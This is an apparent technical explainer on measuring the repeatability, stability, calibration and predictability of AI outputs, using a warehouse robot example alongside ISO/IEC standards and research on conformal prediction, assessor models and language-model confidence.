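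Each of those calculations is deterministic, and so is the server as a whole, because the same set of requests always produces the same set of answers. But a user can't see or control anyone else's requests. For that user, the output depends on how busy the server is.

Version changes have a similar effect over a longer period. A new version of a library may add numbers in a different order, and a new GPU may use different instructions to add them. A new version of the model is a bigger change because its parameters are different, so even careful control of rounding will not preserve the old outputs.

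If the robot processes one frame at a time on its own computer, the batch size stays constant, which removes the main cause of variation in language models. Version changes still matter. ISO/IEC's draft recommends that developers who adapt a network to particular hardware use statistical methods to check that it still meets the thresholds from validation. The check has to include the effect of reordered calculations where applicable.

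### One prompt, 1,000 runs

To measure how much outputs vary, Thinking Machines Lab gave the open language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

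A rounding difference can change a token when the two most probable candidates are almost tied. The model then uses its own text as input for what comes next, so one different token can alter everything after it. Yet both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Anyone trying to predict the exact text would have done badly, while someone predicting only whether the birthplace would be correct could have been right all 1,000 times. (The experiment used a single prompt, so the figure of 80 can't be taken as typical.)

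The lab fixed this by rewriting three operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest to rewrite was attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. Standard software divides those tokens into a number of groups that depends on how much parallel work it needs, so 1,000 tokens might become four groups of 250. The new version fixes the group size at, say, 256, which gives three full groups and one of 232 under any load. With the rewritten operations, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

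The fix makes the model slower. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the lab timed 1,000 requests on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with improved attention took 42, which is 62 per cent longer than the standard. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35 per cent after developers built the lab's operations into SGLang, another program for running language models. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because they come from different software, but much of the original slowdown seems to have come from unoptimised code.

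Tiny numerical differences can also make training fail. In reinforcement learning, developers often use one program to generate a model's answers and another to train the model on them, and the two programs round differently. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when the lab didn't correct for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the lab either corrected for it or made the two programs' results bit-for-bit identical.

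### A repeatability test for the robot

An engineer can turn "repeatable" into a test by fixing the number of inputs, the number of repeats, the quantity to calculate and a pass mark. If the network is deterministic and the images are stored, she runs each image many times, and the network fails if any two outputs for the same image differ.

Tests on real scenes need some statistics because the camera adds noise. ISO's *Measurement uncertainty for metrological applications* (2005) applies analysis of variance to repeatability data, which separates variation within groups from variation between them. The engineer can adapt the layout in part 2 of ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025). Several laboratories each measure the same sample several times, and the analysis estimates the variation within and between laboratories. The robot's test uses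 scenes in place of laboratories.

Suppose she places a mannequin at a measured distance in four scenes, keeps the robot still, and takes three readings of each scene in quick succession. She subtracts the true distance from every reading, so that differences between scenes reflect the network's errors and not where the mannequin was. With invented numbers, the results could look like this:

| Scene | Errors of the three readings (cm) | Mean error (cm) | Variance of the readings (cm²) |
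|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in an open aisle | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Standing in dark clothes | −4, −3, −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Crouching behind a trolley | 14, 16, 18 | 16 | 4 |
| Standing on a wet floor | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 1 |

The within-input variance is the average of the last column. The between-input variance is the variance of the four mean errors, minus the part that comes from the noise in the readings:

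within-input variance = (1 + 1 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 1.75 cm²

between-input variance = 64.67 − 1.75 / 3 = 64.1 cm²

The repeatability standard deviation is the square root of 1.75, or 1.3 centimetres, which gives a repeatability limit *r* of 3.7 centimetres. The standard deviation between scenes is 8 centimetres.

Suppose the braking calculation leaves room for 5 centimetres of run-to-run variation, so the engineer decides before the test that *r* must not exceed 5. Her estimate of 3.7 is below the mark, but it rests on only twelve readings. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for *r* is about 6.3 centimetres, so she can't claim a pass yet. If 50 scenes with ten readings each gave the same within-input variance, the upper limit would drop to about 3.9 centimetres and the robot would pass. (A test for rare failures needs a different calculation and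 far more data.)

Even if the network clearly passed the repeatability test, most of the error would remain, because 97 per cent of the total variance in this example is between scenes. The network places the crouching mannequin 16 centimetres too far away on average, and its three readings differ little from one another. The engineer therefore also needs a limit on the average error in the worst scene, which repeatability doesn't measure.

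ISO's method includes checks for outliers, such as Cochran's test for a group with an unusually wide spread, and allows data to be rejected. Rejection can make sense when laboratories want to describe a measurement method and one of them has mishandled its sample. In a safety test, the odd scene may be what the engineer is looking for, so she should discard a reading only if she can show that the test itself went wrong.

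The same layout works for reproducibility if the groups are different robots or software versions, all tested on the same set of stored images. It doesn't work directly for text or labels because ISO 5725 covers only results on a continuous scale. For those outputs, testers can count how often repeated runs agree. Consistency scores for AI agents are based on the same idea.

### Stability under small input changes

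Repeating one image will never reveal a jump in the output caused by a brighter pixel. To look for such jumps, the engineer can replace the repeats with variants, which are copies of each stored image with slightly different noise or brightness. She doesn't need to know the true distance, because the test only compares outputs with each other.

Variance can hide a rare large error. If 999 of 1,000 variants give the same distance and the other is two metres off, the standard deviation is only about 6 centimetres. A better measure is the number of variants that change the output by more than a stated amount. ISO/IEC's draft takes this approach and requires testers to set a maximum failure rate before the assessment.

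24029-2 goes further than counting. Its stability criterion establishes whether a stability property holds throughout a stated domain of inputs, not just for a set of examples. Whoever uses the criterion must specify the domain, the range of outputs and the property they expect. The standard expresses this in words, but it is easy to write formally. Let *f* be the network and *D* the domain. For a network that assigns labels, the criterion is:

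for every *x* in *D*: *f*(*x*) = *c*

where *c* is the expected label. For a network that returns a number, such as a distance, ISO/IEC ask whether the output "remains stable on the domain". One way to make that exact is to choose a tolerance ε:

for every *x* and *x*′ in *D*: |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ ε

The domain can be a small neighbourhood of one stored image, for example all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than δ. For the robot, the engineer might set δ to one brightness step and ε to 10 centimetres. She can also leave δ unspecified and look for the largest value at which the criterion still holds. The standard calls this the open-ended form.

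The criterion suits domains where the right answer is known to be nearly the same for every input. If *D* also included images of the worker half a metre closer to the robot, the output should change, and a network that passed with a tolerance of 10 centimetres would be dangerous. For a similar reason, ISO/IEC advise against using stability to assess chaotic systems, except to compare one network with another.

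### What a proof covers that sampling does not

According to ISO/IEC, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its level of performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires formal analysis. Testing can't prove it because there are too many possible inputs to try them all. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels. If each can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variants, a number with 4,772 digits. If a million random variants caused no jump in the output, that would be good evidence that jumps are rare among such variants, but an untested one could still cause a jump.

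A formal method can check all the variants at once. In abstract interpretation, for example, the engineer replaces each pixel's value with an interval and carries the intervals through the network's arithmetic. Suppose one unit computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* is between 0.9 and 1.1 and *b* is between 0.4 and 0.6. The result must be between 1.2 and 1.8. Doing this for every unit gives an interval that contains every distance the network could return for any image in the domain. If that interval is no wider than ε, the engineer has proved that the network meets the criterion.

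The calculation can also be inconclusive, because simple intervals don't record which values depend on each other. If *a* is between 0 and 1, then *a* − *a* is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. This extra width builds up from layer to layer, so the final interval may be too wide to prove anything, even for a stable network. Formal methods can therefore produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

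Another type of formal method, the solver, can avoid the slack by working through cases exactly, but the number of cases can become enormous. In many networks, each unit passes on its value if it is positive and returns zero otherwise, so each unit has two cases. If a solver can't settle in advance which case applies to 50 of the units, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion, and an image network can have far more than 50 such units. Good solvers eliminate many combinations early, so proofs don't stop working at one particular network size. The limit also depends on δ, since a wider range of inputs leaves more units unsettled. ISO/IEC acknowledge problems with scalability but maintain that formal methods can be applied to all types of neural network. Even if so, a method can still run out of time or return an inconclusive result.

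Proofs are also usually local. In ISO/IEC's example, a network labels an image as a car, and the property requires it to give the same label after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A proof for one image does not cover the next image in the test set. Global properties hold for all possible inputs, and they are easier to specify when each input has a meaning of its own, as in an air traffic collision avoidance system. "Every image of a crouching worker" is much harder to write as a set of limits on pixels.

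According to ISO/IEC's draft, formal methods can be sound, meaning that whatever they prove is true, but they may be unable to check every property. Statistical methods are not sound, but they can explore the whole input space and find counterexamples. For the robot, it would be sensible to attempt proofs around a few critical images, such as one of a worker crouching at the distance where braking must begin, and to sample everywhere else.

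A proof also applies only to the network the engineer analysed. Developers often convert a finished network to lower-precision arithmetic so that it fits on a small chip, and a library update may change the order in which the network's numbers are added. If the analysis treated the numbers as exact, the network on the robot differs slightly from the one in the proof. A wide margin below ε might be enough to allow for the difference, but if the margin is narrow, the engineer has to include the rounding in the proof or repeat the analysis after each change.

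## Does calibrated confidence make outputs predictable?

If an engineer can't prove that the robot's outputs are right, she can have the network report its confidence in each one, usually as a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability that the output is right. Suppose she adds a second output to the depth network, which labels every image "person in the braking zone" or "zone clear" and includes a confidence for the label. This confidence serves as the predictor in Zhou and colleagues' definition, because it is a probability that the output is valid. But the network produces it together with the output, so it can't replace a forecast made beforehand from features of the task.

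A confidence of 0.95 is informative only if about 95 per cent of the labels given that confidence are right. This agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency is called calibration. It lets people make reliable assumptions about how often the network will be wrong, but not about which labels will be wrong. These assumptions hold only for scenes like those in the calibration data.

### How engineers measure calibration

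Let *ŷ* be the network's label, *y* the true label and *p̂* the confidence. The network is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p* that the confidence can take:

P(*ŷ* = *y* | *p̂* = *p*) = *p*

In words, of all the labels with confidence *p*, a proportion *p* are right. For a continuous quantity such as distance, the network can instead give a coverage interval, which contains the true value with a stated probability. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for AI that reads optical pulse signals, lists this as one way to summarise what is known about a predicted value. The robot's 90 per cent intervals are calibrated if they contain the true distance 90 per cent of the time.

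Few labels share exactly the same confidence, so testers sort them into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0. A reliability diagram has one point per bin, with the average confidence on the horizontal axis and the proportion of right labels on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated network lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of labels in each bin:

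ECE = sum over bins of (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |proportion right − average confidence|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of labels in the bin and *N* is the total. Suppose the engineer tests 1,000 images and gets these results:

| Confidence | Labels | Right | Proportion right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 744 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

ECE = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036

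The choice of bins can change this figure. Suppose half of the 800 labels in the first row had a confidence of 0.92 and the other half had 0.98. Of the 400 labels at 0.92, 388 were right (97 per cent), and of the 400 at 0.98, 356 were right (89 per cent). If the engineer uses one bin from 0.9 to 1.0, the average confidence is still 0.95 and the ECE is still 0.036. If she splits the bin at 0.95, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.09, and the ECE rises to 0.076. In the wide bin, underconfidence in one half cancelled some of the overconfidence in the other.

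Very small bins cause the opposite problem, because chance alone produces gaps. If a perfectly calibrated network reports confidences close to 0.9 and each bin holds only ten labels, the measured ECE will be about 0.07 on average. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines language models that act as judges of other outputs, uses ECE only as a secondary check, with an equal number of outputs in each bin. Its main measures are the Brier score and log loss, which need no bins. (Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened.)

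With a right label counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the engineer's test has a Brier score (average squared error) of 0.1044. This score has a useful decomposition:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty

Miscalibration is the weighted average of the squared gaps. Statisticians usually call this term "reliability", even though a smaller value is better. Resolution measures how far the proportion right in each bin is from the overall proportion right, which is 0.844 here. Base uncertainty depends only on that overall proportion.

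miscalibration = 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.0023

resolution = 0.8 × (0.93 − 0.844)² + 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.844)² = 0.0296

base uncertainty = 0.844 × (1 − 0.844) = 0.1317

The decomposition is exact when all labels in a bin have the same confidence, as in the table. If the engineer corrected the two confidences to 0.93 and 0.50, miscalibration would disappear, but the Brier score would improve only from 0.1044 to 0.1021. Nearly all of the penalty comes from errors that the confidence doesn't distinguish from correct labels.

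### A calibrated network that can't identify its errors

Suppose another network reports 0.9 for every image and is right nine times in ten. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.09 is slightly better than the first network's because it is right more often. But its resolution is zero, so nobody can use its confidence to tell a right "zone clear" from a wrong one.

Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to separate right outputs from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation. The network that always reports 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

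The engineer's first network has 844 right labels and 156 wrong ones, which make 131,664 pairs of one right and one wrong label. The right label has the higher confidence in 74,400 pairs, and the two tie in 51,664. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (74,400 + 25,832) / 131,664, or 0.76.

A network can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated. If it reports 0.52 for every right label and 0.51 for every wrong one, its confidences make no sense as probabilities, yet a threshold between the two values would catch every error. An engineer can repair this network by changing 0.52 to 1 and 0.51 to 0, but no such change can separate right labels from wrong ones for the network that always reports 0.9. Recalibration methods often apply an increasing function to the confidence. Such a function leaves the ranking of the predictions unchanged, as *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World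 Pharmaceutical Data* (2025) points out, so it can't add discrimination that the network lacks.

A designer who wants the robot to stop whenever confidence is low needs both properties. Discrimination determines how many errors the threshold catches, and calibration lets her estimate how many remain.

### Hazardous cases inside a good average

Suppose the network labels 10,000 images, each with a confidence of 0.99, and gets 9,900 right. The ECE is zero. But 100 of the images show a crouching worker, and the network gets only 60 of those right. It gets 9,840 of the other 9,900 right, or 99.4 per cent. The confidence is therefore 39 percentage points too high for crouching workers and 0.4 points too low for the other images. These errors cancel out in the overall ECE.

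*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, has a similar example. A person detector might be overconfident about people in bright clothes and still meet the overall requirement for its uncertainty estimates. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) points out more generally that the usual validation methods don't check whether stated uncertainties are reliable for particular input features.

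*CUBICS* (2026) presents a method that estimates a detector's performance separately for each situation. In a test of person detection, the estimated probability of detecting a person was 0.653 over all situations and 0.650 in clear daylight, but only 0.250 in fog at dawn or dusk, where the estimate was also much less certain. These figures measure recall, the proportion of people detected, rather than calibration, but an average can hide poor calibration in some situations just as it hides poor recall in fog here.

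The obvious remedy is to check calibration separately for each hazardous group *G*, by requiring that P(*ŷ* = *y* | *p̂* = *p*, input in *G*) = *p*. This works only for groups that someone has listed. An uncertainty wrapper, a separate model placed around the network, automates part of the work. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes a version in which a decision tree sorts inputs by factors such as rain or darkness, and each final branch has its own error estimate. The wrapper uses an upper confidence limit to avoid understating the error. If the network is wrong on 6 of the 300 images in a branch, the observed error rate is 2 per cent, but the upper 95 per cent limit is about 3.9 per cent.

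TR 5469 recommends including rare, high-impact events more often in the input data, in proportion to their risk. The statistics in the same clause assume that test data are sufficiently similar to production data. An engineer can't satisfy both with a single calibration set. If half of her images showed crouching workers, the network would be right on about 80 per cent of the whole set. Lowering the confidence from 0.99 to 0.80 would make it too low for ordinary images and still too high for images of crouching workers. She needs extra images of crouching workers to measure the network's accuracy on them, and a representative set to measure its overall accuracy.

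### What TR 5469 and DIN SPEC 92005 ask for

TR 5469 discusses confidence in clause 10.2.2 as one way to detect a possible failure and switch to a backup. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, the strength of a network's output is useful as a confidence but "requires careful calibration to a probability". The clause warns that classifiers "often fail silently", giving wrong outputs with high confidence. This can happen on inputs beyond the training data and on slightly changed versions of familiar inputs, such as adversarial examples, which someone has altered to fool the network. The clause doesn't specify a calibration metric or a maximum error.

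Classifiers need calibration because the formula that produces their confidences does not ensure that those confidences match the proportion of right labels. A network first computes a raw score *z* for each label. A function called softmax then divides *e* to the power *z* by the sum of the same expression over all labels. The results look like probabilities because they are positive and add up to 1.

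Temperature scaling is a common correction. Engineers divide all the raw scores by a number *T*, which they choose so that the confidences fit a set of labelled images kept out of training. If the scores for two labels are 4 and 0, softmax gives a confidence of 0.98, and with *T* = 2 the confidence falls to 0.88, but the chosen label stays the same. (The temperature setting of a language model also divides scores, but to control sampling.) Guo and colleagues popularised the method in 2017, when they showed that the neural networks of the time tended to be overconfident.

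The method works well on data similar to the images used to set *T*. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), it reduced the ECE of four conventionally trained classifiers from 3.5–4.6 per cent to 1.1–1.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

The German standards institute DIN offers DIN SPEC 92005, *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), as a free download. A consortium wrote and approved it, so it reflects a narrower consensus than an international standard does. Clause 7 groups the requirements and recommendations under twelve headings, including statistical confidence, calibration, overconfidence, situation awareness, sources of uncertainty and system integration. An annex gives examples of calibration metrics, correction methods, and reliability diagrams for labels and continuous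 quantities.

It makes sense to treat overconfidence separately from calibration in general. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so it counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally. For the robot, underconfidence may cause unnecessary stops, while overconfidence may cause it to hit someone.

The document doesn't set a pass mark for the robot, because its scope excludes requirements for the uncertainty criteria that safety functions need. Its example of a safety function is detecting people in a hazardous area, which is what the protective stop has to do. The exclusion also covers assistance systems.

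Fraunhofer IESE, a research institute that helped write the document and provided its deputy chairman, recommends it as a foundation for practice and highlights its examples of uncertainty wrappers. The institute isn't neutral, since its researchers have published on these wrappers since 2019. Still, a manufacturer could use the document to decide what to measure and report, but would have to derive the limits from its own hazard analysis.

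### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't require a confidence score at all. It uses the network's errors on known examples to turn each output into a set of possible answers, such as a range of distances, that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, explain the version known as split conformal prediction, which works with any network that is already trained. For the robot's distance estimates, the steps are:

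1. The engineer chooses a tolerated error rate α and sets aside *n* images with known distances that the network didn't learn from.
2. For each image, she computes the absolute difference between the estimated and the true distance.
3. She sorts these errors from smallest to largest and picks the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This error is *q*.
4. For each new image, the system reports the range from the estimate minus *q* to the estimate plus *q*.

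Suppose she has nine images with errors of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 14 and 31 centimetres, and tolerates an error rate of 20 per cent. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so *q* is the eighth smallest error, 14 centimetres. If the network estimates 2.40 metres for a new image, the system reports a range from 2.26 to 2.54 metres.

The method guarantees that the true distance *Y* lies within the range *C* at least as often as she asked for. If no two errors are equal, there is also an upper limit:

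1 − α ≤ P(*Y* in *C*) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)

Together with the new image's error there are ten errors, and the new one is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions from smallest to largest. The range misses the true distance only if the new error is ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2/10.

This argument assumes that the images are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent images from the same warehouse under the same conditions are exchangeable, but consecutive video frames are not, because each closely resembles the one before. Calibration images from summer combined with a new image from winter are not exchangeable either. The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the network, but a poor network will produce very wide ranges.

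Lower tolerated error rates need more data. With the same nine images and a tolerated rate of 10 per cent, *q* is the largest error, 31 centimetres. For 5 per cent, the position is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth error, so the only valid range is infinite. The engineer needs at least 19 images for 5 per cent and at least 999,999 for one in a million.

The guarantee is also an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of calibration images. The coverage she gets from one set of nine images has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around the 80 per cent target. With 999 images and a 90 per cent target, the standard deviation is about one point.

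Guaranteed average coverage does not guarantee coverage for the crouching workers. If they appear in 1 per cent of images, the range could miss the true distance in all of those images and still have 99 per cent coverage overall. In this simple form the range also has the same width for every image, so, like a confidence that is always 0.9, it does not help identify the bad estimates. If engineers have some measure of difficulty, they can scale the errors to make the range wider for harder images. For a protective stop, they might use the estimate minus the true distance as the error, since only overestimates are dangerous. The system would then report a minimum distance to the person.

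### Railway signals

Drivers on French main lines can see signals displayed in the cab, but on many secondary lines they still have to read the lights beside the track. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) tested whether conformal prediction could make an AI detector for these lights more trustworthy. They took 1,395 images from videos of 25 lines, spacing them at least three seconds apart to reduce dependence between them, and marked the signals by hand. A pretrained network called DiffusionDet drew a box around each signal it found. The researchers used 700 images for calibration and 395 for testing.

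The predicted box was meant to contain the whole signal 90 per cent of the time, so the error scores measured how far the true box stuck out on each side of the predicted one. Each of the four sides was allowed an error rate of 2.5 per cent, to keep the total within 10 per cent.

Before the correction, 10.6 per cent of the detected signals were entirely inside their boxes. Adding a fixed number of pixels to each side raised this to 92.1 per cent. Adding margins in proportion to the size of the box raised it to 89.4 per cent, which is compatible with a guarantee that holds on average. The proportional margins made the boxes 2.26 times as large in area. For example, a box 20 pixels wide and 50 high would grow to about 29 by 79.

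These percentages cover only the signals that the network found. If it misses a signal, there is no box to enlarge. In their larger study, with 3,414 images from 41 lines, Andéol and colleagues dealt with this by using conformal risk control, which can limit other kinds of error. One of their measures was the share of the signals in each image that the boxes failed to cover completely, so a missed signal counted as an error. The method finds the smallest margin λ for which:

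(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × *R*(λ) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

*R*(λ) is the average error on the calibration images. With 1,914 calibration images and a tolerated error of 10 per cent, no margin can satisfy this condition if the network draws no box on 191 images that contain signals. Two of the three pretrained detectors, YOLOv5m and DETR-ResNet50, missed too many signals for any margin to satisfy it. The third, DiffusionDet, met the target, with an error of 9 or 10 per cent on the 1,500 test images, depending on the type of margin.

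The ranking of the networks also changed. A version of YOLOv5m with extra training on railway images needed the least enlargement when the researchers counted only detected signals (a factor of 1.33 on their scale), but the most when they also counted missed signals (a factor of about 13). It did well on detected signals because it drew few boxes and drew them accurately. An assessor who saw only the guarantee for detected signals could have picked the wrong network.

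*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) extends the approach to objects' labels as well as their positions. It also controls the confidence threshold for keeping a box, so that enough boxes remain. The user can divide the total allowed error between position and label, for instance 5 per cent for each.

### Calibration under distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it processes in use. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues showed that calibration often gets worse under shift, and recent studies find the same in newer networks.

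*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for general use, on satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one model's ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. The researchers had fitted *T* on clear images, so it did not account for cloud. Combining several models helped somewhat. Using a Gaussian process as the output layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

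A shift can be less visible than cloud. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) trained networks to recognise broad categories from some subtypes and tested them on others, much as if a network had to recognise dogs of breeds it had never seen. On one dataset, temperature scaling reduced the ECE for unseen subtypes from 19.3 to 8.3 per cent, which was still six times the figure for familiar subtypes. On another, it reduced the ECE only from 21.7 to 17.8 per cent. For the robot, the equivalent might be a worker in a hooded rain cape, who should still be labelled "person". A good calibration result for workers in ordinary clothes may not apply to that worker.

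Vector scaling, a more flexible correction, didn't solve this. It adjusts more parameters than temperature scaling and did best on the familiar subtypes, but it transferred worst to the unseen ones, probably because it fitted the calibration data too closely. On a third dataset, its ECE for unseen subtypes was 25.3 per cent, compared with 19.6 per cent for temperature scaling.

In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), recalibration improved the calibration of current image networks under mild corruption but sometimes worsened it under severe shift. Even under severe shift, however, these networks still had a lower ECE after recalibration than older ones. In the pharmaceutical study, which used laboratory data collected over time, recalibration also helped less the further the test data had moved from the calibration data. For large shifts, methods that estimate uncertainty during training did better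 than recalibration.

Developers are therefore trying to improve calibration during training. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its training method had a lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of image corruption. The result is encouraging but comes from the method's developers.

If engineers know how conditions will change, they can sometimes correct for the shift. Suppose low sun appears in 1 per cent of the calibration images but in 10 per cent of the images the robot records in winter. The engineers can count each low-sun image ten times and give the others slightly less weight. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* states that this kind of reweighting requires the relationship between inputs and right answers to stay the same, and the calibration data to include every kind of input that occurs in use. Engineers could not correct for low sun this way if the calibration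 set contained no low-sun images.

### Language models

A language model can state its confidence as a percentage, or developers can compute a figure from the probabilities it assigns to possible tokens. The stated percentages are often poorly calibrated. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters trained to follow instructions report near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. These models are small by current standards, so the figure may not apply to the largest ones.

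Such a model is similar to the network whose confidence is always 0.9, but it is usually not calibrated. If its confidence is 99 per cent for every answer and 70 per cent of the answers are right, developers can replace every 99 with 70. The confidence is then calibrated on average, but users still can't tell which answers to check.

The study found that the entropy of the token probabilities discriminated substantially better. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. With two possible tokens, it is 1 bit if both have a probability of 0.5 and about 0.19 bits if one has a probability of 0.97. But entropy also rises when a model is choosing between two correct wordings. This was the case for Feynman's birthplace in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, where high entropy would have reflected doubt about the wording rather than the fact.

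Some of the overconfidence seems to arise when the model puts its confidence into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads an estimate of accuracy from the model's internal activity and adjusts that activity so that the stated confidence matches the estimate. The method substantially reduced calibration error, compared with the unadjusted percentages, in every model the researchers tested. Whether it also helps users identify wrong answers depends on how well the internal estimate distinguishes them from right ones.

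## Can people or other models tell in advance which outputs will be wrong?

A network produces its confidence at the same time as its output, but people often have to decide earlier whether to rely on a system. For example, a warehouse manager decides at the start of a shift whether a robot can use an aisle with a wet floor. ISO/IEC 22989 defines predictability by the assumptions that stakeholders such as this manager can make. Engineers can therefore test it directly by asking people or a second model to forecast whether the system will be right, then checking the forecasts against the results.

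### How to test a forecast

For the warehouse robot, the test could work like this:

1. The engineer decides what counts as right. Here, a distance estimate is right if it would make the robot stop in time.
2. She chooses the forecasters and shows them all the same record of the robot's earlier results.
3. She shows them new scenes, without the network's output, and asks how likely the network is to be right in each one.
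4. She runs the network on the scenes and marks each estimate right or wrong.
5. She scores the forecasts.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls a forecast "anticipative" if it is made before the system runs, and "reactive" if it is made after seeing the output. Reactive forecasts are easier because a wrong answer sometimes looks wrong. But they come too late to help a manager decide whether to run the system, and their scores aren't comparable with those of anticipative forecasts.

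Suppose a warehouse worker makes forecasts for 200 scenes and uses only two values:

| Forecast | Scenes | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 170 | 162 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 18 | 12 |

The worker's Brier score is 0.074. Someone who knew only that the network is right in 90 per cent of scenes could answer 0.9 every time and score 0.09, so the worker's knowledge of the scenes improves the score by 18 per cent. The AUROC is 0.75. The most worrying result is that eight of the 20 failures happened in scenes where the worker gave the network a 95 per cent chance of being right. The engineer should report these failures separately, because neither figure reveals them and people who expect the robot to stop are more likely to step in front of it.

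### Assessor models

An assessor model estimates the probability that another system will succeed at a task. (A safety assessor, by contrast, is a person.) Developers train the assessor model on the system's past results. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) explains that these results should come from data the system wasn't trained on, because a system usually does better on its training data than on new data.

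For the robot, the engineer would record the features of each test scene, such as light level, floor type and the amount of steam in the air, and whether the network was right. She could then train a standard classifier to predict success from those features. She can use only features known in advance, which rules out the true distance. *Beyond the high score* (2025) points out that the most effective training algorithms don't inherently show how each feature affects the forecast. The manager might therefore learn that the robot will probably fail in aisle 7 without learning why.

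A few features of a task can help predict whether an AI agent will succeed at it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment with navigation tasks from the AnimalAI Olympics, a competition for AI agents. Forecasts based only on the average success rate of all agents had a Brier score of 0.248 (lower is better), and forecasts based on each agent's own success rate scored 0.176. An assessor model given the agent's identity and three features of the task (the reward's size, distance and position along one axis) scored 0.154. The agent Sparklemotion had a higher success rate than Juohmaru, but its successes were much harder to predict.

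The paper also reports results for four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on converting messy data into a standard format. A small assessor model had Brier scores between 0.125 and 0.144. The language models' own confidence was slightly better, at 0.096 to 0.122, but developers had to run the language model to get it. Using the assessor to reject every task with less than a 1 per cent predicted chance of success avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 55.2 per cent on all tasks to 69.2 per cent on those that remained.

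A buyer may therefore want to compare pairs of a system and an assessor model. A less accurate system could be the better choice if its failures are easier to avoid. *PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark for such pairs in which the systems are language models. It supplies the language models' results on individual questions, so researchers can test the assessors' forecasts on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

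### General ability scales

The features in these experiments suit one kind of task, but Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, looked for features that would work for almost any written question. They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates a question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Ten simple additions that must all be right are harder than one, for example, even though the arithmetic is the same. A separate rating measures how hard it is to guess the answer, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by luck.

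A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and calculated each model's ability on every scale. An ability of 4 in logical reasoning means the model has a 50 per cent chance of success at level 4. To stop other demands from distorting this figure, the researchers counted only questions whose ratings on the other scales were no higher than that level.

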